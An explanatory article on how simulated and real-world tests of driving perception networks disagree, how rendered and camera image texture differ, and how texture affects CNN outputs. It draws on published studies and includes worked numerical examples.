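# Detecting deep learning faults in simulation and on real physical systems, and the effect of image texture

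## What is compared when a network is tested in simulation and in the world?

Cars, drones and robots often rely on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a large number of parameters to example data. A perception network turns sensor data, usually camera images, into detections, positions or driving commands. Engineers test most such networks in simulators, where they can repeat dangerous situations and run many tests in parallel. Road testing alone would take too long, because showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would require hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies. But a simulated camera and vehicle only approximate the real ones, so a test can end differently in the two settings. Researchers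 call any difference between a simulated execution or observation and its real counterpart the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap.

Tests of the same network in simulation and in the world can disagree. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used camera images from a single room to train a network to keep a small indoor car in its lane and steer it around obstacles. They then moved the car to a larger room with a different floor colour, narrower lane markings, no centre line and a busier background. They also built a copy of the new track in a simulator, using high-resolution photographs of the floor as its surface. The network completed the course in all three simulated runs, but in all three runs on the physical track it drove the car off the road about 37% of the way round.

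Three runs in each setting is a small sample. If the setting made no difference and three of the six runs were going to fail anyway, all three failures would be in the physical runs one time in twenty. The same experiment also found the opposite disagreement, with more runs. On a track in the original room, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the network left the road in all five simulated runs and in none of the five physical ones. Chance would produce that split one time in 252.

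### Fault, prediction error and failure

A failure is an observed event in which the whole system violates a requirement, such as the car leaving its lane. A prediction error is the difference between the network's output on one input and the correct output. Here, it means that the steering command is too large or too small. A fault is a defect in the network, its training data or its design that can cause failures.

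In the larger room, the failure is clear and the prediction errors could in principle be measured, but the fault is harder to identify. An obvious candidate is that the training data came from a single room, though the researchers blame the change in visual conditions and argue that the network was adequately trained. Three departures from the road do not show which explanation is right.

Studies rarely compare the faults found in simulation with those found in the real world. In their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 132 of the 235 studies compared simulated and real data or executions directly. Among the studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception outputs, 96 compared driving behaviour, and 34 reported safety events such as collisions. Only eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate, and none of the mapping's metric categories counts faults. When researchers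 say that a test result transfers, they mean that the test had the same outcome in simulation and on the physical system, which does not show that both runs exposed the same defect.

In the small-car experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a driving system made of separate modules, which located obstacles with a depth sensor and a hand-written clustering method. On the harder track, the physical car failed in four of eight runs, twice by leaving the road and twice by hitting an obstacle. With simulated sensor data in place of the real data, the same car failed in two of eight runs, but it hit a different obstacle and left the road at a different place. Comparing only the number of failures would suggest partial agreement. To find the cause, the researchers had to give the planning module the true positions of the obstacles. The failures then disappeared, so the fault was in perception.

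A single defect could also make a network fail different tests in simulation and in the world. Suppose a network copes badly with faint lane markings, and the markings are faintest on a left-hand bend in the simulator but on a straight stretch under a window on the physical track. A test-by-test comparison would record two disagreements, even though an engineer who investigated the simulated failure would have found the defect behind both. Counts of matching outcomes can therefore understate what simulation reveals about faults, as well as overstate it.

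### Offline and online testing

In offline testing, engineers run a network on a fixed set of inputs that its outputs do not influence. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, score such a test by the mean absolute error over n images:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |θⱼ − θ̂ⱼ|

Here θⱼ is the correct steering angle for image j and θ̂ⱼ is the network's output. In online testing the network works in a closed loop. It receives an image and outputs a steering angle, the vehicle moves accordingly, and the next image comes from the new position. Ul Haq and colleagues then measure the vehicle's largest distance from the centre of the lane during a run and treat 1.5 metres or more as a violation. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) draws nearly the same distinction between model-level and system-level testing.

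The two kinds of test can disagree because errors add up in a closed loop. The three steering networks that Ul Haq and colleagues studied had mean absolute errors of roughly 0.9 to 1.4 degrees on recorded road images. By simple geometry, a constant error of one degree to the left on a straight road would move a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres 1.5 metres sideways within about 22 metres if nothing corrected it. Errors of one degree that alternate between left and right would barely move the car sideways, although their mean absolute error is the same. Only a closed-loop test shows whether a real network, which would receive images of its own drift, steers back. It might not if its training data held few images from off-centre positions.

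Whether a test is online (closed-loop) or offline (open-loop) is a separate choice from whether its images are rendered or recorded, so a claim about one does not by itself support a claim about the other. Most online testing takes place in simulators, because putting an untested network in charge of a vehicle is expensive and often dangerous. Ul Haq and colleagues ran all of their own online tests in a commercial driving simulator. Offline tests can use real images, such as a folder of photographs from a dashboard camera.

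### Between full simulation and full reality

Several test setups fall between a purely simulated run and a drive on a physical track. They differ in where the images come from and what physically moves.

| Arrangement | Images that reach the network | Motion of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Rendered | Computed |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Rendered from the physical vehicle's position | Physical |
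| Mixed reality | Camera images with virtual objects inserted | Physical |
| Physical testing | Camera images | Physical |

Lambertenghi and colleagues built all four around their small car and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the car drove across a real floor while a motion-capture system measured its position 100 times a second. The simulator rendered the view from that position, and the network received this image instead of the camera's and sent its commands to the real motors. In the mixed-reality tests, the simulator rendered only selected objects, such as an obstacle, and software laid them over the live camera image, so the background, lighting and sensor noise stayed real.

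Researchers also choose the size of the vehicle. Stocco and colleagues used a one-sixteenth scale car on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, at no more than 5 km/h. Such a car has a real camera, real motors and real delays, but it lacks the speed, suspension and mass distribution of a road car. Agreement between a scaled car and its simulator is therefore mainly evidence about scaled cars. Full-size vehicles appear more often in the wider literature (76 studies in the 2026 mapping, against nine with a small vehicle or robot), but much of that work concerns vehicle dynamics and control. Closed-loop experiments that test a learned driver both in simulation and on a real vehicle, and count its failures, have mostly used scaled cars and small networks.

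The labels are used less consistently than the table suggests. Stocco and colleagues call a complete physical car on a track "hardware-in-the-loop", whereas in the mapping study the term applies only to a physical part, such as a control unit, that receives simulated inputs. For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues describe each experiment in the mapping by six components: the road and weather, the other road users, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each component may be simulated, real or a mixture.

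### The table of paired outcomes

Suppose a team runs the same tests in simulation and in operation, meaning on the physical system in its real environment (including test tracks). Each test then falls into one of four categories.

| | Fails on the physical system | Passes on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | a: failure in both | b: false alarm |
| **Passes in simulation** | c: missed failure | d: pass in both |

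A missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm because it leaves the team confident in a system that fails. After a false alarm, engineers spend time looking for a defect that may exist only in the simulator. The same network in the same car produced a missed failure in the larger room and a false alarm with the obstacles near the bend.

Two rates summarise the table. The share of real failures that simulation finds is a/(a + c). The share of simulated failures that are real is a/(a + b). Overall agreement, (a + d) divided by the number of tests, is a poor substitute for either because it can be high when both are low. In an invented set of 100 tests with a = 2, b = 3, c = 6 and d = 89, simulation and reality agree 91% of the time, but simulation finds only two of the eight real failures, and three of the five simulated failures are not real.

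The two practical questions about simulators are two readings of this table. A team that finds failures in simulation and asks whether they recur in operation reads along the top row, from a to b. A team that has seen a failure in operation and tries to reproduce it in simulation reads down the left-hand column, from a to c. Each procedure leaves part of the table empty. Re-running only the simulated failures on a physical car can never turn up a missed failure, and reconstructing only real failures can never turn up a false alarm. (The field's labels "sim2real" and "real2sim" mean something else. A real2sim study uses real-world data to build or calibrate a simulation, and need not reproduce any failure at all.)

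The share of simulated failures that are real also depends on the choice of tests. A simulator might flag 80% of the tests that fail in the real world and wrongly flag 10% of those that pass. If half the tests in a set are real failures, 89% of the simulated failures will be real. If only 2% are, as might happen in ordinary driving, the figure for the same simulator drops to 14%. Experimenters usually pick hard tests because easy ones produce few failures to compare, so a high share of confirmed failures in an experiment is a poor guide to the share in routine use.

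Filling in the table's cells takes judgement. The network tested in simulation may not be the same as the one tested in the world. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran one network throughout, but Stocco and colleagues trained each of their three designs twice, once on simulated laps and once on real ones, so some of the disagreement they measured may come from the training rather than the test. The car's position can also be measured differently. Stocco and colleagues knew the car's exact distance from the centre of the road in their simulator, but on the physical track they estimated it from camera images with an average error of 2.3 centimetres, enough to change whether a car near the edge is judged to have failed. They also distinguished between a car that left the road and recovered and one that never came back, and the table changes depending on whether the first counts as a failure.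 Finally, when a test fails in four runs of eight, its cell depends on whether one failed run is enough to count as a failure or a majority is needed.

### Where the gap lies

When the outcomes differ, the cause may be the sensor data the network receives or the way the vehicle responds to the network's commands. The perception gap is the part of the sim-to-real gap that comes from sensor data. For example, a rendered image of a bend differs from a camera image taken at the same spot. The actuation gap is the part that comes from steering, braking, throttle and vehicle dynamics, as when the same command turns the physical car more sharply or slightly later than the simulated one. These two gaps cover most of the sim-to-real gap on an empty indoor track, but traffic adds to it because simulated drivers and pedestrians may behave differently from real ones.

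In a closed loop, differences in images and in the car's motion also affect each other. A car that takes a bend slightly wider than its digital twin soon faces a different view, so its images would differ even if the renderer were perfect. An offline test on matched images isolates the perception gap, but it shows only prediction errors, not failures. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing can also separate the two effects. The physical car moves both in these tests and in fully physical runs, so a difference between their results points to the images as the cause.

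Images can differ in the position and shape of objects, in lighting, in noise and in texture. Texture is the fine spatial variation of brightness and colour within a surface, such as the grain of asphalt, as distinct from the outline of objects, such as the edge of a lane marking. A simulator can put the edge at exactly the right pixels and still get the grain wrong.

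## Why does the texture of rendered images differ from that of camera images?

The texture of a rendered road comes from a stored image of asphalt and a calculation of how light falls on it. In a camera image, the texture comes partly from the road and partly from the camera, which blurs away some of the road's detail and adds variation of its own.

### Asphalt in a renderer

A renderer represents the road's shape as a mesh of flat triangles and covers it with a material image, usually a photograph or painting of asphalt. Graphics programmers call this image a "texture", a narrower use of the word. A material image 2,048 pixels wide might cover two metres of road, or about a millimetre per pixel, so detail finer than that is missing. The renderer repeats the image like a floor tile, so the same dark stone reappears every two metres. Artists hide the repetition by adding cracks, stains and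 tyre marks.

Lambertenghi and colleagues built a digital twin with 48-megapixel photographs of a real floor. Such photographs can reproduce the floor's actual marks, but they also contain the lighting at the time and noise from the camera. In the simulator, that noise becomes part of the floor and stays in place as the car moves, whereas the noise of a live camera changes with every frame.

The renderer then applies a reflectance model, a formula for how much of the light arriving from one direction leaves the surface in another. A simple model scatters light equally in all directions, which makes asphalt look like printed paper. Better models add a roughness value and a second stored image of small surface tilts, so each stone has a bright side and a dark side. Few include the shadows that stones cast on one another when the sun is low.

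Simulators also approximate lighting. A simulator that produces 50 images a second has 20 milliseconds for each, which is too little time to trace all the light that bounces between road, cars and buildings. Many engines compute some of this light in advance or add a constant amount everywhere, which flattens the soft shading in pits and under vehicles. Hagn and Grau (2022) point out in *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation* that game engines also trade accuracy for speed and for an appearance that people find convincing, and that their lighting calculations are hard to inspect.

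Distance removes more detail. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one image pixel at 30 metres covers a strip of road about 3 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres long. That strip contains roughly 18,000 pixels of the material image. Averaging them all for every image pixel would take too long, so the renderer stores copies of the material image, each half the size of the previous one, and reads from the copy whose pixels best fit the strip. If it chooses a copy to fit the strip's length, it also blurs the road sideways. Anisotropic filtering avoids this by taking several samples along the strip. With either method, the distant road fades to an almost even grey.

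Anti-aliasing and tone mapping also affect fine detail. Slanted edges look jagged when a renderer samples the scene at only one point per pixel, so anti-aliasing averages several samples per pixel or blends successive frames. Blending frames also softens the grain. Tone mapping then converts the computed brightness to 256 levels per colour. This increases the grain's contrast where the tone curve is steep and reduces it where the curve is flat, as it often is in the brightest areas. Unless noise is added deliberately, rendering the same view twice usually produces identical images.

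### Asphalt in a camera

A lens spreads the light from each point of the road over a small spot. The wide-angle lens simulated in *Neural Network Generalization* (2019) produces a spot about 1.5 micrometres across at the centre of the image, less than the width of a typical pixel in a car's camera, so it removes little detail there. Poor focus removes much more. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces the contrast of stripes four pixels apart by about 70%, but reduces the contrast of stripes 20 pixels apart by only 5%. Lenses also bend different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes along edges (chromatic aberration).

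The car moves while the camera's shutter is open. At 50 km/h and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, it travels 14 centimetres, which blurs the stones in nearby asphalt into streaks along the direction of travel. The stones stay sharp in a rendered image if the renderer draws each frame at a single instant.

A colour filter array over a camera's sensor lets only red, green or blue light through to each pixel. In the common Bayer pattern, half the pixels measure green, a quarter measure red and a quarter measure blue. Software then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels. This step, called demosaicing, softens fine detail and can put false colours on narrow stripes.

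The sensor also adds noise. Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons they release in a pixel varies from one exposure to the next, with a variance equal to the mean. The electronics that read the pixel add a roughly constant amount:

σ² = μ + r²

Here μ is the mean signal in electrons, r is the read noise and σ is the standard deviation of the total. A pixel that collects 2,000 electrons on average, with a read noise of 3, has a variance of 2,009 and a standard deviation of about 45 electrons. If the pixel can hold 10,000 electrons (its full well) and the camera maps that range onto levels 0 to 255, the deviation is about 1.1 grey levels, compared with zero for a plain renderer.

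A shaded pixel that collects only 200 electrons has a standard deviation of about 14.5 electrons, or 0.4 grey levels. That is 7% of its signal, compared with 2% for the sunlit patch. Cameras then apply a gamma curve, which brightens dark tones. With a typical curve, the noise in the finished image is about 1.25 grey levels for the sunlit patch and 1.4 for the shaded one.

Camera noise of one grey level is hardly visible against the grain of nearby asphalt. It matters more in the sky, on a painted car door and on the distant road, where the lens and pixels average out the texture of the stones. The noise is added after this averaging, so it does not fade with distance. A rendered road becomes smooth towards the horizon, while a camera image of the same road keeps a faint grain that is mostly noise.

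Later processing changes this grain. Simple demosaicing fills in a missing green value with the mean of four neighbours, which halves the standard deviation of the noise at that pixel and correlates it with theirs, so specks turn into small blotches. Denoising averages similar pixels and can erase faint asphalt grain along with the noise. Sharpening raises the contrast on both sides of an edge, sometimes leaving a thin halo, and amplifies the remaining noise. JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards weak, fine variation in each by rounding, so some grain disappears and block edges may become visible.

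The texture of a camera image depends on the camera as well as the road. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018) compares KITTI and Cityscapes, two sets of real street images recorded in cities in the same region, in similar weather and at similar times of day. The KITTI images are more blurred and overexposed, and the Cityscapes images have a distinct colour cast. A simulator therefore has to match a particular camera.

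### Three measures of texture

The power spectrum measures how much of an image's variation is coarse and how much is fine. A Fourier transform splits the image into striped patterns of different spatial frequencies, in cycles per pixel, and the power at a frequency is the squared strength of its stripes, averaged over all directions. In photographs, power falls with frequency f roughly as

P(f) ∝ 1/f^α

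with α near 2, so that doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. A smaller exponent means richer fine detail, a property that *VibrantLeaves* (2025) exploits to generate artificial textures. *SSDA* (2026) reports an average exponent of 2.19 for 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, with a standard deviation of 0.40. That spread is wide enough for a single rendered image to look unusual by chance, so a fair comparison needs matching scenes or many images.

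Blur makes power fall more steeply at high frequencies, while pixel noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, makes it fall less steeply. But the edges of objects also add power at high frequencies, so a rendered image with edges that are too crisp and surfaces that are too clean could have the same exponent as a camera image.

Local binary patterns look at the immediate surroundings of each pixel. Duminil, Ieng and Gruyer (2024), in *A Comprehensive Exploration of Fidelity Quantification in Computer-Generated Images*, give the standard formula for P neighbours on a circle of radius R:

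LBP = Σ s(gₚ − g꜀) × 2ᵖ, for p = 0 to P − 1

Here g꜀ is the brightness of the central pixel, gₚ is that of neighbour p, and s is 1 if the difference is zero or more and 0 otherwise. With eight neighbours, each pixel gets a code from 0 to 255, and a histogram of the codes describes the texture. Every pixel in a perfectly even rendered sky gets the code 255, because every difference is zero. Noise of a single grey level scatters the codes widely, because the code depends only on the sign of each difference. Duminil and colleagues compared KITTI with Virtual KITTI, a synthetic copy of some of its sequences, and found a clear disparity in the sky and another in the shading of trees.

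A grey-level co-occurrence matrix counts how often one brightness occurs at a fixed distance and direction from another. Take a patch of 4 by 4 pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 3, first smooth and then with noise that raises four pixels by one level and lowers four others by one:

```
Smooth       Noisy
1 1 2 2      1 2 2 1
1 1 2 2      0 1 3 2
1 1 2 2      1 0 1 2
1 1 2 2      2 1 2 3
```

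Each row has three pairs of horizontal neighbours, so each patch has 12 pairs. The table gives the count for every combination, with the smooth patch's count before the arrow and the noisy patch's count after it.

| Left pixel | Right pixel 0 | Right pixel 1 | Right pixel 2 | Right pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| **1** | 0 → 1 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 3 | 0 → 1 |
| **2** | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
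| **3** | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

Eight of the 12 pairs in the smooth patch lie on the diagonal, where both pixels are equally bright, compared with only one in the noisy patch. Contrast, a common summary, is the mean squared difference in brightness between the two pixels of a pair. It rises from 4/12 (0.33) in the smooth patch to 14/12 (1.17) in the noisy one, although both patches have the same average brightness.

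### Measurements on driving images

Duminil and colleagues applied these ideas to four real and four synthetic sets of driving images. They trained small neural networks to tell real images from synthetic ones. One network received co-occurrence matrices, another local binary patterns, and a third wavelets, which split an image into bands of coarser and finer detail. They used each network's output, the probability that an image is real, as a fidelity score. They also calculated another score with a formula based on statistics of the co-occurrence matrix.

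| Basis of the score | Average scores, four synthetic sets | Average scores, four real sets |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence matrices | 0.05–12% | 91–99.8% |
| Local binary patterns | 2–23% | 60–95% |
| Wavelets | 2–51% | 76–99% |
| Formula from co-occurrence statistics | 34–48% | 62–74% |

The two groups do not overlap on any measure. However, the networks trained on images from the same eight sets that supplied the test images, so they could have used anything that distinguishes those sets, such as a particular camera or file format. The formula needs no training, but the researchers chose its components after seeing which ones separated the same real and synthetic sets. The scores are also unstable. Virtual KITTI scored 0.05% on co-occurrence matrices in the main comparison, but both the original and a later version scored about 39% in a separate test on two of its scenes. These results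 show that real and synthetic driving images are easy to separate by texture, at least for city streets in clear daylight, but they do not show which rendering step is responsible.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving*, criticise such texture measures for being sensitive to weather, lighting and scene. Their own method uses the early layers of an image-recognition network, which respond to small local patterns, and records how strongly each pair of patterns occurs together anywhere in the image. A second network is trained to compress these values into 64 numbers that place all real images close together and each set of synthetic images apart. A synthetic set's style gap is the distance between its average and the average of the real images.

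The most useful comparison in the study is between Virtual KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, a newer version with better rendering. The style gap fell from 0.316 to 0.275 but remained above the 0.103 scored by test images from KITTI itself. Both versions copy the same KITTI sequences, so differences in street layout cannot explain the drop. SHIFT, a synthetic set not used in training, scored 0.210, compared with 0.143 for nuScenes, a real set also not used in training. SHIFT's score is lower than Virtual KITTI's, but this does not prove that its images are more realistic, because the training deliberately pushed Virtual KITTI away from the real images.

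Style in this sense includes colour and lighting as well as texture. The same study also measured ordinary image quality. On one measure, NIMA, where a higher score means a better-looking picture, KITTI scored 3.73 and both synthetic copies scored 4.56. The cleanness and sharpness that make a rendering a poor imitation of a camera image can also give it a higher quality score. Duminil and colleagues likewise noticed sharper contours and more saturated colours in synthetic images.

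### Which differences can a better simulator remove?

Rendered and camera images differ in more than texture. In their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a camera recording with a similar simulated view and mark four discrepancies. One is the general appearance of the image, and the other three concern objects in the scene: the model of the vehicle, the road markings and the way road users look. Zavadski, Kalšan and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation*, report that even highly realistic renderings differ noticeably from real street images in architecture, vegetation, the appearance of objects and the characteristics of the camera.

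Engineers can reduce this difference in three main ways. They can buy or build better assets (the three-dimensional models and material images). They can use physically based rendering, which simulates how light travels through the scene according to the laws of optics. They can also add a camera model, which applies the effects of a lens and sensor to the rendered image.

| Difference | Better assets | Physically based rendering | Camera model |
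|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and variety of objects | Largely | No | No |
| Position of objects | No | No | No |
| Grain, dirt and wear on surfaces | Largely | Partly | No |
| Shadows and reflected light | No | Largely | No |
| Colour cast and exposure | No | Partly | Largely |
| Blur, noise and compression | No | No | Largely, for a well-measured camera |

Fixing misplaced objects requires a better map or scenario. Dirt and wear have to be part of the assets, because the renderer can only light the surfaces it is given. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a synthetic set of traffic-sign images, uses a neural network to generate dirt and wear for the signs. Physically based rendering lights such surfaces more realistically, but it can add grain because it samples light paths at random. This grain depends on how difficult the lighting is to calculate, and it behaves differently from sensor noise.

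The most complete camera models simulate light from the scene through the lens to the sensor. In *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (2019), a traffic simulator places the cars and pedestrians, and a ray tracer computes the light at each wavelength and follows it through the glass elements of a lens. A sensor model then turns the light into pixel values. *Neural Network Generalization* used the same approach for 4,000 city scenes. Its library held nearly 100 cars, 80 pedestrians and more than 200 buildings, and a better lens or sensor model would not increase that variety. *ISETAuto* (2021) and *ISETHDR* (2024) continued this work, and *ISETHDR* used driving scenes with both very bright and very dark areas.

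Hagn and Grau used a simpler method, applying chromatic aberration (colour fringes), blur, noise, automatic exposure and a gamma curve to rendered street scenes. They measured the starting values from real Cityscapes images, using about ten with evenly coloured areas for the noise and another ten with traffic signs near the edges of the frame for the chromatic aberration. They then adjusted the values to reduce the difference between two networks that label every pixel of a street scene, one trained on the synthetic images and the other on Cityscapes. They measured this difference by scoring both networks on each image in a set from Cityscapes and comparing the two distributions of scores.

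The camera effects reduced that distance from 32.67 to 27.48 on a scale of 0 to 100. On real images, the average overlap between the synthetically trained network's predicted regions and the correct ones rose from 40.36% to 47.63%. A gain of seven points is large for a few lines of image processing, but about five-sixths of the distance remained. The camera model leaves out demosaicing, denoising, sharpening and compression, so the result does not show how much a complete model could achieve.

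Carlson and colleagues chose the strength of each camera effect at random for every image instead of matching one camera. They trained a car detector on 2,975 images from Virtual KITTI and tested it on real KITTI images, using average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed cars and false detections. Adding the effects to the training images raised the score from 54.6 to 61.9, while training on all 21,000 images without them raised it only to 58.3. Each of the five effects also helped on its own, by between 2.8 points (exposure) and 6.5 points (chromatic aberration). Adding only Gaussian noise to the full set lowered the score by 1.3 points, so the benefit did not come from simply disturbing the images.

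Some of the gain probably has little to do with simulation. When the researchers added the same effects to 2,975 real KITTI images and trained the detector on those, its score on other KITTI images rose by 2.8 points, even though the training and test images came from the same camera. Random camera effects make training data more varied, which often helps a detector. These experiments used a detector from 2015, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current networks.

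The stage at which a simulator adds noise also matters. Photon noise depends on how much light reached the pixel, and a finished 8-bit image has lost that information in its brightest areas, where every value above the limit has become 255. Hagn and Grau therefore worked on rendered images with a linear brightness scale and no such limit. *VALERIE22* (2023), a set of synthetic street scenes with a similar camera model, also used such images. Images from a video game provide less information. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) added lens distortion, noise and white balance to frames from Grand Theft Auto V, and its experiments assume that the game used an ideal pinhole camera.

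The last steps of the camera's processing are the hardest to simulate. Carlson and colleagues note that manufacturers generally keep their colour processing secret, and Hagn and Grau had to estimate the gamma curve because some makers of industrial cameras do not publish it. A team that owns the camera can photograph test charts and grey cards to measure blur, noise and colour response. Denoising and sharpening are harder to measure because both may vary with the content of the image, and a photograph of a flat grey card reveals little about how they will change an image of asphalt.

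## How does a change of texture alter what a trained network outputs?

Texture differences as small as camera noise can change a network's output, because the first layers of most perception networks compare each pixel with its close neighbours.

### Filters, noise and normalisation

Many perception networks are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The first layer of a CNN contains filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the filter's response is the sum of the pixels under the grid, each multiplied by its weight. The example below shows two simple filters applied to a patch of plain road and a patch at the edge of a lane marking. Each patch appears first smooth and then grainy.

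```
Edge filter     Detail filter
-1  0  1        -1 -1 -1
-1  0  1        -1  8 -1
-1  0  1        -1 -1 -1

Smooth road     Grainy road     Smooth edge     Grainy edge
50 50 50        52 47 51        50 50 200       52 47 203
50 50 50        48 55 49        50 50 200       48 55 198
50 50 50        50 46 52        50 50 200       50 46 202
```

The edge filter's response to the marking is 450 in the smooth patch and 453 in the grainy one, a change of less than 1%. The detail filter's response to the road rises from 0 to 45, although the road's average brightness is 50 in both patches and the marking has not moved. Blur and denoising push the detail filter's response back towards 0. A CNN learns its filters in training rather than having a designer choose them, but they usually include some that respond to edges and some that respond to fine detail.

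Noise brightens about as many pixels as it darkens, but its effects do not cancel out, because CNNs usually replace negative responses with zero. If each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of one grey level, the detail filter's responses have a standard deviation of √72, or about 8.5. Half of them are negative and become zero, which leaves an average of about 3.4, compared with 0 on a perfectly smooth surface.

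Before this step, many CNNs rescale the responses with batch normalisation:

y = γ × (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β

Here x is a filter's response, and m and v are the mean and variance of that filter's responses on the training images. Training also sets γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both m and v stay fixed after training, even if new images have a different texture.

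Suppose a network learns from camera images in which grain and noise vary each pixel by three grey levels. The detail filter's responses then have a standard deviation of 25.5, which normalisation scales to 1 (taking m and β as 0 and γ as 1). Setting the negative values to zero gives an average of 0.4. A rendered surface with no grain gives 0 everywhere. If the network instead learned from rendered images with a variation of only half a grey level, normalisation divides by 4.2. Camera images then produce values six times as large as those in training, with an average of 2.4.

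The next layer multiplies these values by its weights and adds the results to those from other filters. The change has almost no effect if the weight on the detail filter is close to zero, but a large weight may move the sum outside the range that occurred in training, so that later layers also receive unfamiliar values. The network may then label a patch of road as pavement or output a steering angle that is a degree off.

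Training determines how large that weight is by adjusting the network's weights to reduce prediction errors on the training images. The network can use any pattern that reduces these errors, such as the outline of a car or the smoothness of its paint. Grain helps to distinguish asphalt from car paint and sky, so a network that labels street scenes may well depend on it.

### The texture-bias debate

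The best-known evidence that CNNs depend on texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories. Ten people and four CNNs trained on ImageNet then classified the images.

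Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave the shape 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

One likely reason is that small patches are nearly enough to classify ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, without information about how they fitted together. It included the correct category in its first five guesses for 70% of the images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these images gave the shape 81% of the time in the conflict test. The architecture was the same, so the preference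 for texture must have come largely from the training images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures still contain colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so it covers more of the image than the shape does. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons of the objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

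Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When CNNs could answer with any ImageNet category, they gave the shape's category for 4% of the images and the texture's for 21%, so about three-quarters of the answers matched neither. The usual score also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

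Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images from the same 16 categories.

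| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture reduced | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 76.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP, a ViT trained on images and captions | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

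Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, such as the parts of an object, rather than on texture. The images were 224 pixels wide, so the squares were about 75 pixels across in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. The large drop from the coarse grid to the fine one suggests that the ordinary ResNet-50 uses structures of roughly that size, which is far larger than the grain of asphalt. But the finer grid also adds more artificial edges, which alone could mislead a network.

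The results probably understate the importance of texture. With almost the same settings, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine variation. The researchers also chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, and in easy images a cue can weaken more before the answer changes. Even so, the basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, which would be serious in a car.

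Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a texture, but Burgert and colleagues would count a single bottle in it as local shape. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with 6,000 images from categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as an hourglass, or mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each test image contained only one of the two cues. On these images, ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 in the conflict test. The original claim of a strong texture bias therefore looks overstated, but texture still affects what these networks output.

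Texture also matters more for some tasks than for others. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same CNN on satellite and aerial photographs, reducing the texture lowered its accuracy much more than it did with everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas differ mostly in their surface patterns, so a drone that classifies the ground below it may be more sensitive to rendered texture than a car that detects other cars.

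### Transformers and large pretrained encoders

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and combines information from all of them in every layer, instead of building up from neighbouring pixels. Transformers usually normalise with the mean and variance of the current input, which removes one source of mismatch, the difference between stored values and those of the current input. An unusually strong response to grain can still shrink the other values normalised with it.

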